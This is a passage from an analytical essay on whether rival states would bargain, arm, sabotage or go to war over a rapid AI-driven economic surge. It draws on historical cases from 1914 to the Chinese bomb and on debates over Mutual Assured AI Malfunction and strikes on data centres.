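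The transfer may not have to be large. In the earlier example, the rival's chance of victory fell from 0.6 to 0.3 in one period. If the leader gave up enough power to leave that chance at 0.345, the condition for war would no longer hold, and the leader would still keep about 85 per cent of its gain in military power. Partial transfers could therefore restore a bargain, at least when the shift is only slightly too large.

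Chadefaux devotes much of his paper to reasons why this might not work, several of which apply to a surge. In his basic model, capabilities are useful only for fighting, so giving up a cannon doesn't make anybody poorer. But robot factories provide both income and military strength, so the leader can't hand over one without the other. Chadefaux suggests that China, for example, might be unwilling to reduce its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours.

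When income and power come from the same source, Chadefaux finds that a bargain can fail if the two sides value the future differently. A patient rising state can make large concessions today because its growth will soon make up for them. An impatient one won't make them, and a patient declining state would rather fight than accept a long decline. Chadefaux guesses that democracies tend to be less patient than autocracies, which would make a rising democracy facing a declining autocracy the most dangerous pairing. An American surge watched by China would fit that description. He warns that nobody can observe how patient a state is and that linking patience to types of government is risky, so this is not a strong reason to prefer a Chinese surge.

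Some advantages can't be divided into small concessions. A country either has a nuclear weapon or it doesn't, so a concession might leave the rival far too weak or give the leader reason to fear the rival. An AI system that could find every hidden submarine would create the same problem. Knowledge is also hard to give up, because researchers can't forget a better algorithm. Chadefaux thinks intangible strengths are less of an obstacle than they seem, since they mostly matter in combination with material ones. That argument applies fairly well to AI as long as AI needs enormous numbers of chips, which a leader could transfer or agree not to build.

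A transfer large enough to satisfy one rival might also leave the leader vulnerable to another. The European Coal and Steel Community of 1951 shows that countries can sometimes solve such problems. It put French and German coal and steel under a common authority, which Chadefaux describes as a guarantee against a sudden shift in power without holding back Germany's growth. But Germany had just lost a war and was under occupation when the talks began. A leader in the middle of a surge would negotiate from a much stronger position.

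### Ambiguity or speed

The RAND and Perry World House volume includes a disagreement about which part of an AI race is most dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues that it is the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives. Governments assume the worst during this period because they can't tell how capable their rivals' systems are, what those rivals intend or when they would use force. She therefore thinks moving quickly could be safer than prolonging the uncertainty, provided rivals can observe the progress.

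Kreps assumes that governments could see published test results, the scale of computing and other signs of progress, while the details of the models stayed secret. She also hopes that AGI would help governments understand each other by simulating how a crisis might unfold. Different countries could build their own simulators and agree on how to test them. This part of her argument seems weaker for a surge with one clear leader. A rival would have little reason to trust a forecast from the leader's AI, and the rival's own AI might not be good enough to check the forecast.

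Miles Brundage worries that the strategic situation could change within weeks or months, so a country could reach, or seem to reach, a point of no return very soon after its rivals noticed the danger. A rival might then feel that it had to strike on incomplete information. He thinks a massive gap in economic growth rates is one of the changes that could provoke an attack. He calls such an attack pre-emptive, but it would usually be preventive.

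He also doubts that the Cold War is a reassuring precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union had years to develop ideas about deterrence, set up military contacts and learn how to avoid accidents. A fast AI race would leave little time for this. Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027, computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. AI progress since they wrote in 2025 has been much closer to Brundage's prediction.

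Kreps and Brundage worry about partly different causes of war. Kreps's argument is mostly about private information, which better observation can reduce. A fast shift in power creates a commitment problem, which remains even if both sides know everything. In the worked example, speeding up the change removes the period in which the rival's chance of victory is 0.45, and this eliminates the only bargain the rival would accept. Faster progress would therefore be safer only if it reduced the risk of war from uncertainty by more than it increased the risk from the commitment problem.

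Better information can also make war more likely. Powell argues that Britain went to war in 1939 because it had become increasingly confident about what Hitler wanted and was unwilling to accept it, not because it misunderstood his demands. A rival that is unsure about a surge may wait for more evidence, then decide to fight once the evidence is clear.

However, Kreps's case for observation doesn't depend on her case for speed. A slow and visible surge would give a rival time to bargain and fewer reasons to assume the worst. Industrial growth is more likely than AI research to fit that description, since even yearly doubling is slow compared with the weeks or months that Brundage fears. But satellites would not settle the question that worries a rival most, which is whether the growth is civilian or military. Brundage doubts that outside signs alone can distinguish the two in computing, and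 the same goes for many factories.

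## How rivals responded to visible buildups in the past

Several governments have watched a rival grow stronger and known roughly when its buildup would mature, though none faced an economy that doubled every year. Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 went to war. Britain outbuilt the German navy but gave way to the United States. American officials considered attacking the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes but decided against it. For decades, the United States also traded with China and helped it grow.

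### Germany and Russia before 1914

Russia rebuilt its army after losing a war with Japan in 1905. In 1913 it agreed with its ally France to build a large number of railways to carry Russian troops to the German border faster. In the summer of 1914 it adopted a "Great Programme" to enlarge its peacetime army by roughly 40 per cent by 1917. The outline was publicly known. In March 1914 the German newspaper *Kölnische Zeitung* published a report from St Petersburg that Russia would be ready for war in three years.

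The railways mattered because of Germany's war plan. The General Staff expected to fight France and Russia together, and planned to beat France in about six weeks while Russia was still assembling its troops. If Russia could assemble them much faster, the plan would fail. In 1913 the staff's chief, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, had cancelled the main alternative, a plan for a large eastern campaign. According to 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, this in effect prevented Germany from fighting Russia without fighting France first.

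In May 1914 Moltke told his Austrian counterpart that waiting would reduce their chances, because Germany could not compete with Russia in manpower. A few weeks later he told the German foreign secretary that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that he saw no alternative to a preventive war. Schools History's *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war* quotes both conversations. Ferguson thinks "pre-emptive" is more precise than "preventive", but Moltke was worried about 1917 and did not expect Russia to attack that summer.

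Germany had other options. It had enlarged its army in 1913 and could have done so again, since it conscripted only about half its eligible young men, while France took more than 80 per cent. But a bigger army needed new taxes, which the German parliament and states were reluctant to approve. Germany could also have tried to reach a settlement with Russia.

Historians still disagree about how far fear of Russia caused the war. Fritz Fischer argued that Germany bore the main responsibility, and that domestic instability and a belief that time was against Germany drove its leaders to fight before 1917. According to a review on the forum H-Diplo/ISSF, Marc Trachtenberg reexamined the documents Fischer used and found many of his readings overdrawn or misleading. He doubts that domestic pressure pushed Germany into expansion, but accepts the standard view that this was a preventive war. Other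 historians think the German chancellor wanted a quick Austrian victory over Serbia and gambled that Russia would stay out. The political scientist Dong Sun Lee emphasises Germany's war plan, which shaped both its motive for preventive war and its opportunities for diplomacy.

German generals had asked for preventive wars before. Moltke's uncle asked in 1875 and 1887, and Moltke's predecessor, Alfred von Schlieffen, asked in 1905. Political leaders refused each time, and Schlieffen's request probably led to his dismissal. Germany would have had a much better chance in 1905 than in 1914, because Russia had just lost a war and was in revolution. A general's fear of decline was therefore not enough to start a war. In 1914 Russia's buildup also had a completion date, and the assassination of the Austrian heir had created a crisis in which the civilian leaders were willing to take the risk.

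Russia's Great Programme was meant to enlarge its army by 40 per cent in three years. Even if the German army had stayed the same size, growth at that rate would have doubled the Russian army's relative size only about every six years. Russia's economy was growing only slightly faster than Germany's. The Russian army collapsed in 1917, the year the programme was due to finish, but Germany still lost the war.

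### Britain and the German navy

Britain was watching a German naval buildup while Germany watched Russia. A German law of 1898 provided for 19 battleships, and another in 1900 doubled the planned number to 38, to be ready by about 1920. The building schedule was public. Alfred von Tirpitz, the minister behind these laws, hoped to deter Britain with a fleet so strong that the Royal Navy could not destroy it without becoming too weak to face other enemies. He called this the "risk theory".

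Tirpitz knew that Britain might attack before the German fleet was ready, and he called the intervening years the "danger zone". Britain had set a precedent in 1807, when it bombarded neutral Copenhagen and seized the Danish fleet to keep it from Napoleon. Admiral John Fisher, who took charge of the Royal Navy in 1904, suggested to King Edward VII that Britain do the same to the German fleet, but the king reportedly told him he must be mad.

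Britain built more ships instead. It also made an alliance with Japan and settled its colonial disputes with France and Russia, which let it bring warships home. In 1906 it launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made older ones obsolete, and both countries had to start again. Three years later the British government warned that Germany might have 17 such ships by the spring of 1912. The Admiralty asked for six new ones, some ministers wanted four, and after a public outcry the government ordered eight. Germany had nine by that spring. Even with a published schedule to work from, the British had greatly overestimated how fast German shipyards would build.

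By August 1914 Britain had 29 modern battleships and battlecruisers, and Germany had 17 or 18. The risk theory had failed, as 1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Military Planning* notes, and the German fleet never became large enough to fight the Royal Navy on the terms German planners wanted. Britain spent about 2 per cent of its national income on its navy, and at that price it could stay ahead without attacking anyone. The two countries did go to war in 1914, but the immediate cause was Germany's invasion of Belgium.

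### Japan in 1941

Japanese naval planners measured their security by the ratio of their fleet to the American one. In 1907 they set a target of at least 70 per cent of American naval strength, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, Japan accepted 60 per cent in battleships, though its strategists doubted this would be enough to win. The U.S. Naval Institute recounts that Japan's chief delegate demanded limits on Pacific island fortifications to compensate. Japan left the treaty system at the end of 1936.

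In July 1940, a month after France surrendered to Germany, the American Congress passed the Two-Ocean Navy Act. It authorised expanding the fleet by about 70 per cent, including 18 aircraft carriers and seven battleships. EBSCO's *United States Begins Building a Two-Ocean Navy* explains that the idea had gained support because Germany and Japan both threatened American interests. Japan saw the programme as a mortal danger, although it was only part of the reason for the expansion. Shipyards would deliver most of the big ships from 1943 onwards.

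In a widely quoted projection, Japanese planners expected to have about 70 per cent of American naval strength at the end of 1941, 65 per cent in 1942, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944. The American lead would thus double in about two and a half years. According to the fleet history *Imperial Japanese Navy (IJN)*, Japan drew up its own building plan in May 1941, but the navy ministry did not expect to start it until 1942 or to finish all 159 ships until 1950.

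Japan's other deadline came from its fuel supply. After Japan moved troops into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States, which had supplied about four-fifths of Japan's oil, stopped the shipments. Japan had enough in storage for perhaps two years, and less if it fought. It could get more either by withdrawing from China, which the army refused to do, or by seizing the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. Its leaders assumed that seizing them would bring the United States into the war, so they decided to attack the American fleet first. They hoped early victories would persuade the Americans to settle.

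The oil embargo explains the timing of the attack at least as well as the shipbuilding does. Without it, Japan might have waited another year, even as its naval strength fell relative to America's. The United States meant the embargo to restrain Japan. But it cut off an essential supply while the naval balance still favoured an attack, which gave the Japanese navy another reason not to wait.

### American debates about the Soviet bomb

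After 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its officials knew that this would end. But the first Soviet test, in August 1949, came far sooner than they had thought possible, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*.

Some American officers wanted to use the US atomic monopoly while it lasted. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, found that support for the idea extended well beyond a few eccentrics. In 1947 a board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the United States redefine aggression so that it could strike before an enemy caused serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, forwarded the report to President Truman with the relevant paragraphs marked. They said the decision was political but did not argue against the recommendation.

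The military case for attacking the Soviet Union had a serious flaw. A 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but might unite the population and strengthen its will to fight. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could overrun much of Western Europe.

In April 1950 a group of officials led by Paul Nitze of the State Department gave Truman a policy paper, *NSC 68*, with a forecast of the Soviet stockpile.

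| Date | Soviet bombs forecast |
|---|---|
| Mid-1950 | 10–20 |
| Mid-1951 | 25–45 |
| Mid-1952 | 45–90 |
| Mid-1953 | 70–135 |
| Mid-1954 | 200 |

The paper named 200 bombs as the critical level because it assumed that 40 to 60 per cent would reach their targets, and that 100 bombs on American targets would "seriously damage this country". This is the clearest example of a rival working out when its window would close. The forecast implies that the stockpile would double every 11 to 14 months, close to the yearly doubling in a growth surge. It proved fairly accurate, since later estimates put the Soviet stockpile at about 150 bombs in 1954 and 200 in 1955.

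NSC 68 rejected preventive war. Nitze's group expected that an atomic attack would not make the Soviet Union surrender and that a long war would wreck Western Europe. They also thought a surprise attack would disgust many Americans and allies, making a decent peace harder to build afterwards. They accepted a pre-emptive strike only if a Soviet attack was already on its way. They recommended a rapid buildup instead. American military spending rose from 6 or 7 per cent of national output to about 13 or 14 per cent in 1953, although much of that paid for the Korean War.

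The argument over preventive war continued in public in August 1950, when the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, called for a willingness to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards the air force removed General Orvil Anderson from his command for saying that he could break up Russia's "five A-bomb nests in a week". Time's *Background For War* (1950) acknowledged that preventive war was attractive because American atomic superiority would never be greater, but called it "military nonsense" because the United States would lose more than it gained. The magazine argued that if Western Europe rearmed, the United States would be better placed for a war in 1953 than in 1950, even though its atomic lead would have shrunk. By 1954 the United States had about 1,700 nuclear weapons.

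Truman later wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile also attributes the outcome to an American ideal of never striking first and to uncertainty about which Soviet actions would justify a strike. These scruples probably mattered, but a president without them would still have faced the Soviet army in Europe.

### The Chinese bomb

President Kennedy came closer to approving an attack on China's nuclear programme. Burr and Richelson used declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) to show that his administration went well beyond discussing one. In January 1963 the CIA's director heard that Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be "intolerable".

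American intelligence knew from spy planes and satellites where several of China's nuclear sites were. In 1960 it had estimated that the first test would most likely come in 1963. But it had little information from inside the programme, and analysts assumed that China was making a plutonium bomb, so they focused on a suspected reactor at Baotou. The first bomb used enriched uranium, and a raid on Baotou alone would have left the enrichment plant at Lanzhou intact.

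In April 1963, at Nitze's request, the Joint Chiefs listed ways to make China sign a nuclear test ban, including sabotage, a blockade, conventional air attacks, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. The chiefs called overt force unrealistic unless the Soviet Union cooperated or at least approved. In July, Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would act himself or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested and said having the bomb would make China more restrained.

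Kennedy then discussed commando raids with Taiwan's security chief, Chiang Ching-kuo, but asked whether China would shoot down the planes before 300 to 500 men could reach such distant targets. The Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing in December, after Kennedy's assassination. The plan needed so many flights that they suggested studying the use of nuclear weapons for the same job.

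The most careful analysis came late, from Robert Johnson, a State Department planner. He concluded in October 1963 that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of military power in Asia, because the United States could destroy China but China could not destroy the United States. He expected China to stay cautious. In April 1964 he reported that an attack would delay the Chinese programme by perhaps four or five years, that it might miss unknown sites, and that China would probably rebuild underground. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. But he thought destroying the programme would remove an immediate reason for India to build a bomb. George Rathjens, a government arms control official, later objected that Johnson had given too little weight to this benefit, and that losing even two or three big cities would hurt the United States far more than China.

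President Lyndon Johnson, who faced an election in November 1964, decided against attacking alone. On 15 October, intelligence analysts predicted that China would test a nuclear weapon within six to eight months. China did so the next day. The disaster Kennedy had feared did not follow, and Burr and Richelson think few people would now dispute that restraint was wise.

Robert Johnson's work may be the most useful part of this history for a rival considering stopping a growth surge. Kennedy's advisers had spent two years collecting photographs and options before Johnson thoroughly examined how much harm a Chinese bomb would do. After he did, the case for attacking looked weaker. A similar study could strengthen the case for stopping a surge if the leader's growth really did threaten to give it a decisive advantage.

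### Britain, the United States and China

The American economy was about the same size as Britain's in 1870 and 2.3 times as large by 1913, so the ratio was doubling about every 35 years. The British could see this growth in trade statistics. In 1902 the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, wrote that Britain could have reduced the United States to a manageable size by intervening in the American Civil War, and that a nation does not get two such chances. He thought nothing could now restore equality.

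Britain gave way to the United States in one dispute after another. In 1895 the Americans demanded arbitration over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana, and Britain eventually agreed. It gave up its right to a share in any Central American canal in 1901, and a British judge sided with the Americans over the Alaskan border in 1903. It then withdrew most of its warships and garrisons from the region. Canada would have been very hard to defend, and Britain had more pressing rivals in Europe. Britain also lost fairly little by conceding. The arbitrators in the Venezuelan case awarded it most of the disputed land, and British leaders didn't expect the Americans to use their strength to invade Britain or starve it.

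Since 1980 the United States has been in something like Britain's position. At market exchange rates, China's economy was about a tenth the size of America's, or somewhat less, in 1980 and about three-quarters in 2021, so the ratio doubled every 12 to 14 years. For most of that time American governments encouraged this growth. They first wanted a partner against the Soviet Union, then a trading partner, and many officials hoped a richer China would become freer. The United States gave China normal trade terms in 1980 and supported its entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001.

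American policy changed in 2017, when the government's national security strategy described China as a competitor trying to displace the United States in Asia. Tariffs followed in 2018 and chip controls in 2022. By 2017 China's economy was nearly 30 times as large as in 1980, according to official Chinese growth rates. An economy that doubled every year would grow that much in less than five years, so its rivals would have about one presidential term to make the kind of policy change that took the United States decades.

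### Explaining the difference

| Case | Doubling time | Known date | Could the rival outbuild it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and Russia, 1914 | About 6 years (Russian army) | 1917 | German generals thought not | War |
| Britain and the German navy | About 20 years (planned battleships) | About 1920 | Yes | Arms race |
| Japan and the United States, 1941 | 2.5 years (ratio of fleets) | 1943–44 | No | War |
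| United States and the Soviet bomb | About 1 year (Soviet bombs) | 1954 | Yes | Arms race |
| United States and the Chinese bomb | No arsenal yet | About 1963 | Already far ahead | Acceptance |
| Britain and the United States | 35 years (ratio of economies) | None | No | Concessions |
| United States and China since 1980 | 12–14 years (ratio of economies) | None | Hardly tried | Trade, then restrictions |

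The speed of a buildup is a poor guide to whether rivals went to war in these cases. The Soviet nuclear stockpile grew fastest and nobody attacked it, while Germany went to war over a much slower change. However, bomb counts exaggerate how fast power shifted, because the Soviet Union started from almost nothing and the United States was building too. If we consider only broader military forces, Japan faced the fastest shift, and it did go to war.

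In both cases that led to war, the buildup had a completion date, and neither of the buildups without one led to war. Advocates of war can use such a date to argue against waiting. But the German navy laws and the Soviet forecast also had dates, and governments used those to plan their own buildups.

Hostility helps explain why Britain armed against Germany but made concessions to the United States, even though the American economy was growing faster. It doesn't explain why the United States left Stalin's and Mao's programmes alone.

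The expected cost of war best fits these cases as an explanation, provided it is weighed against what the rival could achieve without fighting. American planners expected to lose Western Europe in a war with the Soviet Union and to gain only a few years by bombing China, and in both cases they could stay ahead by building more weapons. German generals hoped to beat France in six weeks, and Japanese leaders hoped for a short war and a settlement. Both believed they could not win an arms race. Britain could not have won an arms race against the United States either, but it had little to fear from losing one.

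This explanation is partly circular, because historians infer what leaders expected from what they chose to do. Leaders also believe what suits them. In August 1941 a Japanese government institute simulated a war with the United States and concluded that Japan would lose, but the government attacked anyway. There are also only six or seven cases, depending on whether the two nuclear programmes count separately. Both wars involved hostility, a deadline, a building race the attacker couldn't win and hope of a quick victory, so they can't show which of these mattered most.

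A growth surge with a one-year doubling time would be faster than any of the broader shifts. If the American fleet had doubled relative to Japan's every year, Japan's fleet would have fallen from 70 per cent of its size to about 9 per cent in three years, rather than to 30 per cent. A rival without a surge of its own could not respond as Britain did to Germany, by outbuilding it, so its position would be more like Japan's. But if either side had nuclear weapons, a war could be far more destructive than German or Japanese leaders expected theirs to be.

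None of these rivals both faced a race it could not win and expected a nuclear war if it fought. The Soviet Union in the 1980s came closer to meeting both conditions. Its economy was falling behind America's, and it had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. Its leaders chose arms control and withdrawal from Eastern Europe. But the Soviet economy was falling behind by only a percentage point or two a year.

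## Sabotage and strikes to slow a leader

A rival that can neither match a surge nor reach a bargain over it could try to slow the leader by means short of all-out war, such as sabotage, cyberattacks or a few air strikes. American officials considered such action against China in the 1960s. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) based Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on this possibility. They see sabotage as the default response to an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, and want governments to turn it into a more stable form of deterrence.

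The argument has four premises: rivals can see a bid for dominance coming, they fear what it would do to them, they can disrupt it, and they think disruption is safer than waiting. The attacks would form an escalation ladder, from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with milder attacks gives the other side a chance to back down.

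The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, but MAIM relies on the threat of sabotaging a project before it is finished rather than retaliating after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that sabotage could deter a state even if nobody could prove who was responsible, because the threat doesn't depend on retaliation.

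In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives rough probabilities for a scenario in which the United States leads China in developing artificial superintelligence (ASI). He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops ASI. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that its attacks will delay American AI development by at least six months. If they do, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down, which is the outcome most likely to end in a large war.

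### Recognising a bid for dominance

Deterrence usually needs a red line, a limit the other side knows it must not cross. Hendrycks's main example is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing AI research without people. The fullest criticism of this red line is *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI does not object to deterrent threats in principle. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2023 that countries agree to halt frontier AI development and be willing to bomb data centres that broke the agreement.

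MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, and three of them concern the red line. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, outsiders must be able to monitor the line, and the deterring state must be able to explain it clearly. The other four are that the deterring state has the means to carry out its threat, that it has the will to do so, that the threat outweighs what the other side could gain, and that the other side responds to costs and benefits.

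Automated research is a poor red line by these standards. It comes so late that little time might remain before the leader gains a decisive advantage. A laboratory would also approach it gradually, as AI took over one research task after another, so no single step would clearly justify an attack. A model built for ordinary programming would also be better at AI research, whatever its developers intended.

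MIRI also finds the plan circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope the threat of sabotage would let states demand inspections of each other's projects, but a state would need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. This circularity adds to the difficulty of judging AI progress from outside, which is the main objection to MAIM in AI Frontiers.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney similarly argues that Russia flies its aircraft more cautiously near NATO countries than it would if none were ever shot down. Both examples, though, involve events that everyone would notice when they happened, whereas there might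 be no particular day on which a government could say that research had been automated.

Analysts also disagree about whether a rival would notice in time. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to see the trend and respond. If the takeoff were much faster, China might be caught unprepared, and if it were much slower, the United States might never gain a decisive advantage. Sabotage takes less time than building a competing industry. In the earlier example of a nine-month response lag, a rival with its own satellites and an attack already prepared could skip the wait for published statistics and most of the six weeks for the response to take effect. The lag would then be about five and a half months, nearly all of it spent interpreting the evidence and deciding what to do.

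### Whether rivals would be afraid enough

Hendrycks and Khoja expect a state with sole control of superintelligence to be able to dominate everyone else, perhaps by neutralising their nuclear weapons. No promise of restraint would reassure its rivals, because the state could not bind itself to keep it (the commitment problem). They add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models.

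Delaney gives several reasons why China might be less alarmed. Even a superintelligent AI would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon, and influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. A leading United States might also prefer not to crush a defeated China, because a confrontation could divert resources from explosive growth at home and forfeit gains from trade. This last reason is stronger in a growth surge than in most rivalries, because each month of diverted investment would give up so much growth. But it would reassure China only if China trusted the Americans to reason the same way.

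In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that China might prefer to let the United States reach AGI first. It could then copy the results and use them faster than the Americans. In that case China would prioritize espionage, and sabotage would damage what it hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

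Governments don't yet seem to be thinking the way MAIM predicts. Mazarr reports in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and that Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual contest in which the use of AI matters as much as its quality. He expects AI to improve in many uneven steps, with no single moment at which one country could impose its will. He accepts that this calm could end if leaders came to believe in a single decisive threshold. A visible industrial surge might lead them to believe in one, since it would show them that AI had already transformed one economy.

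### How much delay an attack buys

MIRI expects sabotage to delay a determined AI project but doubts that it could stop one. If an attacker corrupted a training run, the developers could go back to a saved copy. If an attacker damaged hardware, the operators would probably notice and cut the power before the damage spread to most of it. An AI programme also runs on several kinds of hardware in many places, under different owners.

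Hendrycks and Khoja give more weight to the weak points, which include the exposed data centres and the supply of the best AI hardware. They think powerful states could block that supply for months or years. But a single data centre matters less than it might seem, because even Colossus 2 holds well under a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity.

Most of the evidence on delay comes from attacks on nuclear programmes. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it could start operating. The raid closed that route to a bomb, but Iraq began working on calutrons the next year. A decade after the raid, it was perhaps two years from its first weapon. Nobody can say how much time Israel gained, because historians disagree about how useful Osirak would have been for making a bomb. Some think the raid made Iraq try harder. It certainly made Iraq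 harder to watch, because the calutrons stayed secret for about nine years, while inspectors and French technicians had known about the reactor.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. It is the best-known cyberattack to have destroyed industrial machinery. According to MIRI, it probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced the broken machines and continued enriching uranium.

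In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites. A leaked early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Iran then restricted international inspections, and inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. In 2026, less than nine months after the first bombing, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The second attack was a much wider war, but its timing suggests that neither government regarded the first bombing as a lasting solution.

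These attacks delayed their targets by between a few months and several years. In at least two of the cases, the attacker could also no longer observe part of the programme it was trying to stop. An attack on an AI leader could similarly reduce visibility by prompting the leader to scatter and hide its computers.

But a delay of a few months could matter much more in AI than in a nuclear programme. The best Chinese models have recently trailed the best American ones by two to ten months, depending on the measure. Six months of disruption to the leader could therefore close the gap or even reverse it. The same delay wouldn't do much for a country that was far behind and not catching up.

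### Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres

Iran attacked American-owned data centres during the 2026 war, though not to slow anyone's progress in AI. MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reports that swarms of Iranian drones attacked the day after the United States and Israel launched their opening strikes. The drones hit several sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military.

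Amazon reported structural damage, power interruptions, and water damage from putting out fires. Six months later, in September, it said it could not recover data stored only in one of its three groups of data centres in the Emirates. Its whole Bahrain region was effectively offline. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reports permanent losses of customer data in both countries. Amazon was replacing the damaged equipment but gave no date for reopening.

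In July the Revolutionary Guard also said it had hit Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain, this time with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) traces the claim to Iranian state-linked media, and in September Amazon dated the disruption to March. The March strikes are much better documented.

The strikes support both sides of the argument about sabotage. Drones put large commercial data centres out of action for more than six months, so such buildings are easy to damage and slow to repair. But most customers resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. A country with data centres spread across a continent could probably move its most important AI work in the same way if it had spare chips elsewhere.

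The damage may also have slowed new construction. The Emirates had planned a 5 GW data-centre complex in Abu Dhabi and announced that OpenAI would be its first tenant, taking a fifth of the capacity. According to MSN, OpenAI had still not signed a lease by September and the deal appeared to have stalled, though the attacks may not be the reason. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates were considering underground data centres, which would leave less for outside observers to see.

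These sites were within easy reach of Iran, whereas most American data centres are thousands of kilometres from any hostile country. But distance isn't complete protection. James Fearon notes in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that Ukraine attacked airfields with weapons it had smuggled deep into Russia. AI sites are also more likely to become targets once a war has started for another reason. In a war over Taiwan, Mueller suggests, either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken or coerce it.

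### Attacking or waiting

The last premise of MAIM is that disruption is safer than waiting. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), published by RAND, was one of the first critiques. In Mazarr's later summary, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr also thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because peace then depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first.

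Rehman and colleagues also doubted that the threat would deter anyone, since a leader that halts its own project is certain to lose it, while one that carries on loses it only if the sabotage works. If success is worth 100 to the leader and trying costs 10, the leader will carry on unless it expects sabotage to succeed at least 90 per cent of the time. If success is worth 1,000, the figure rises to 99 per cent. Osirak and Stuxnet suggest that sabotage is far less reliable than that.

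Hendrycks and Khoja answer that racing would burden the leader with much more than the expense of the project itself. The leader would have to spend heavily on protection, and each attack would show that its rival was willing to go further. If these burdens raised the cost of trying from 10 to 50, sabotage would need to succeed only half the time to deter a leader whose prize was worth 100. This answer is reasonable but relies partly on fear of further escalation. MIRI warns that a threat to punish the whole country is more likely to lead to escalation than a threat to disable one project.

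Burdette and Demelash asked more generally when a state would launch a preventive attack over AGI. Their framework has four variables: the size and character of the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The risk is lower if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a country that is behind can still hope to catch up. They applied the framework to three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

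They also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The attacker would then be the leader, and the target a country that was catching up. This is probably because a government with AGI knows what the technology can do and may have better weapons because of it, while a government without AGI has to act on forecasts. In an industrial surge, the leader would also see a rival rushing to build its own data centres and robot factories, and could attack a country it would have left alone had that country stayed behind.

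The later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions, but its comparison refers to "preventive attacks" where the 2025 working paper had "preventive war". The distinction matters because a limited strike need not become a war, and leaders who believe that may be more willing to order a strike. Jack Clark, who writes the newsletter Import AI, infers from the paper that explaining to leaders how powerful AI might become could itself make an attack more likely.

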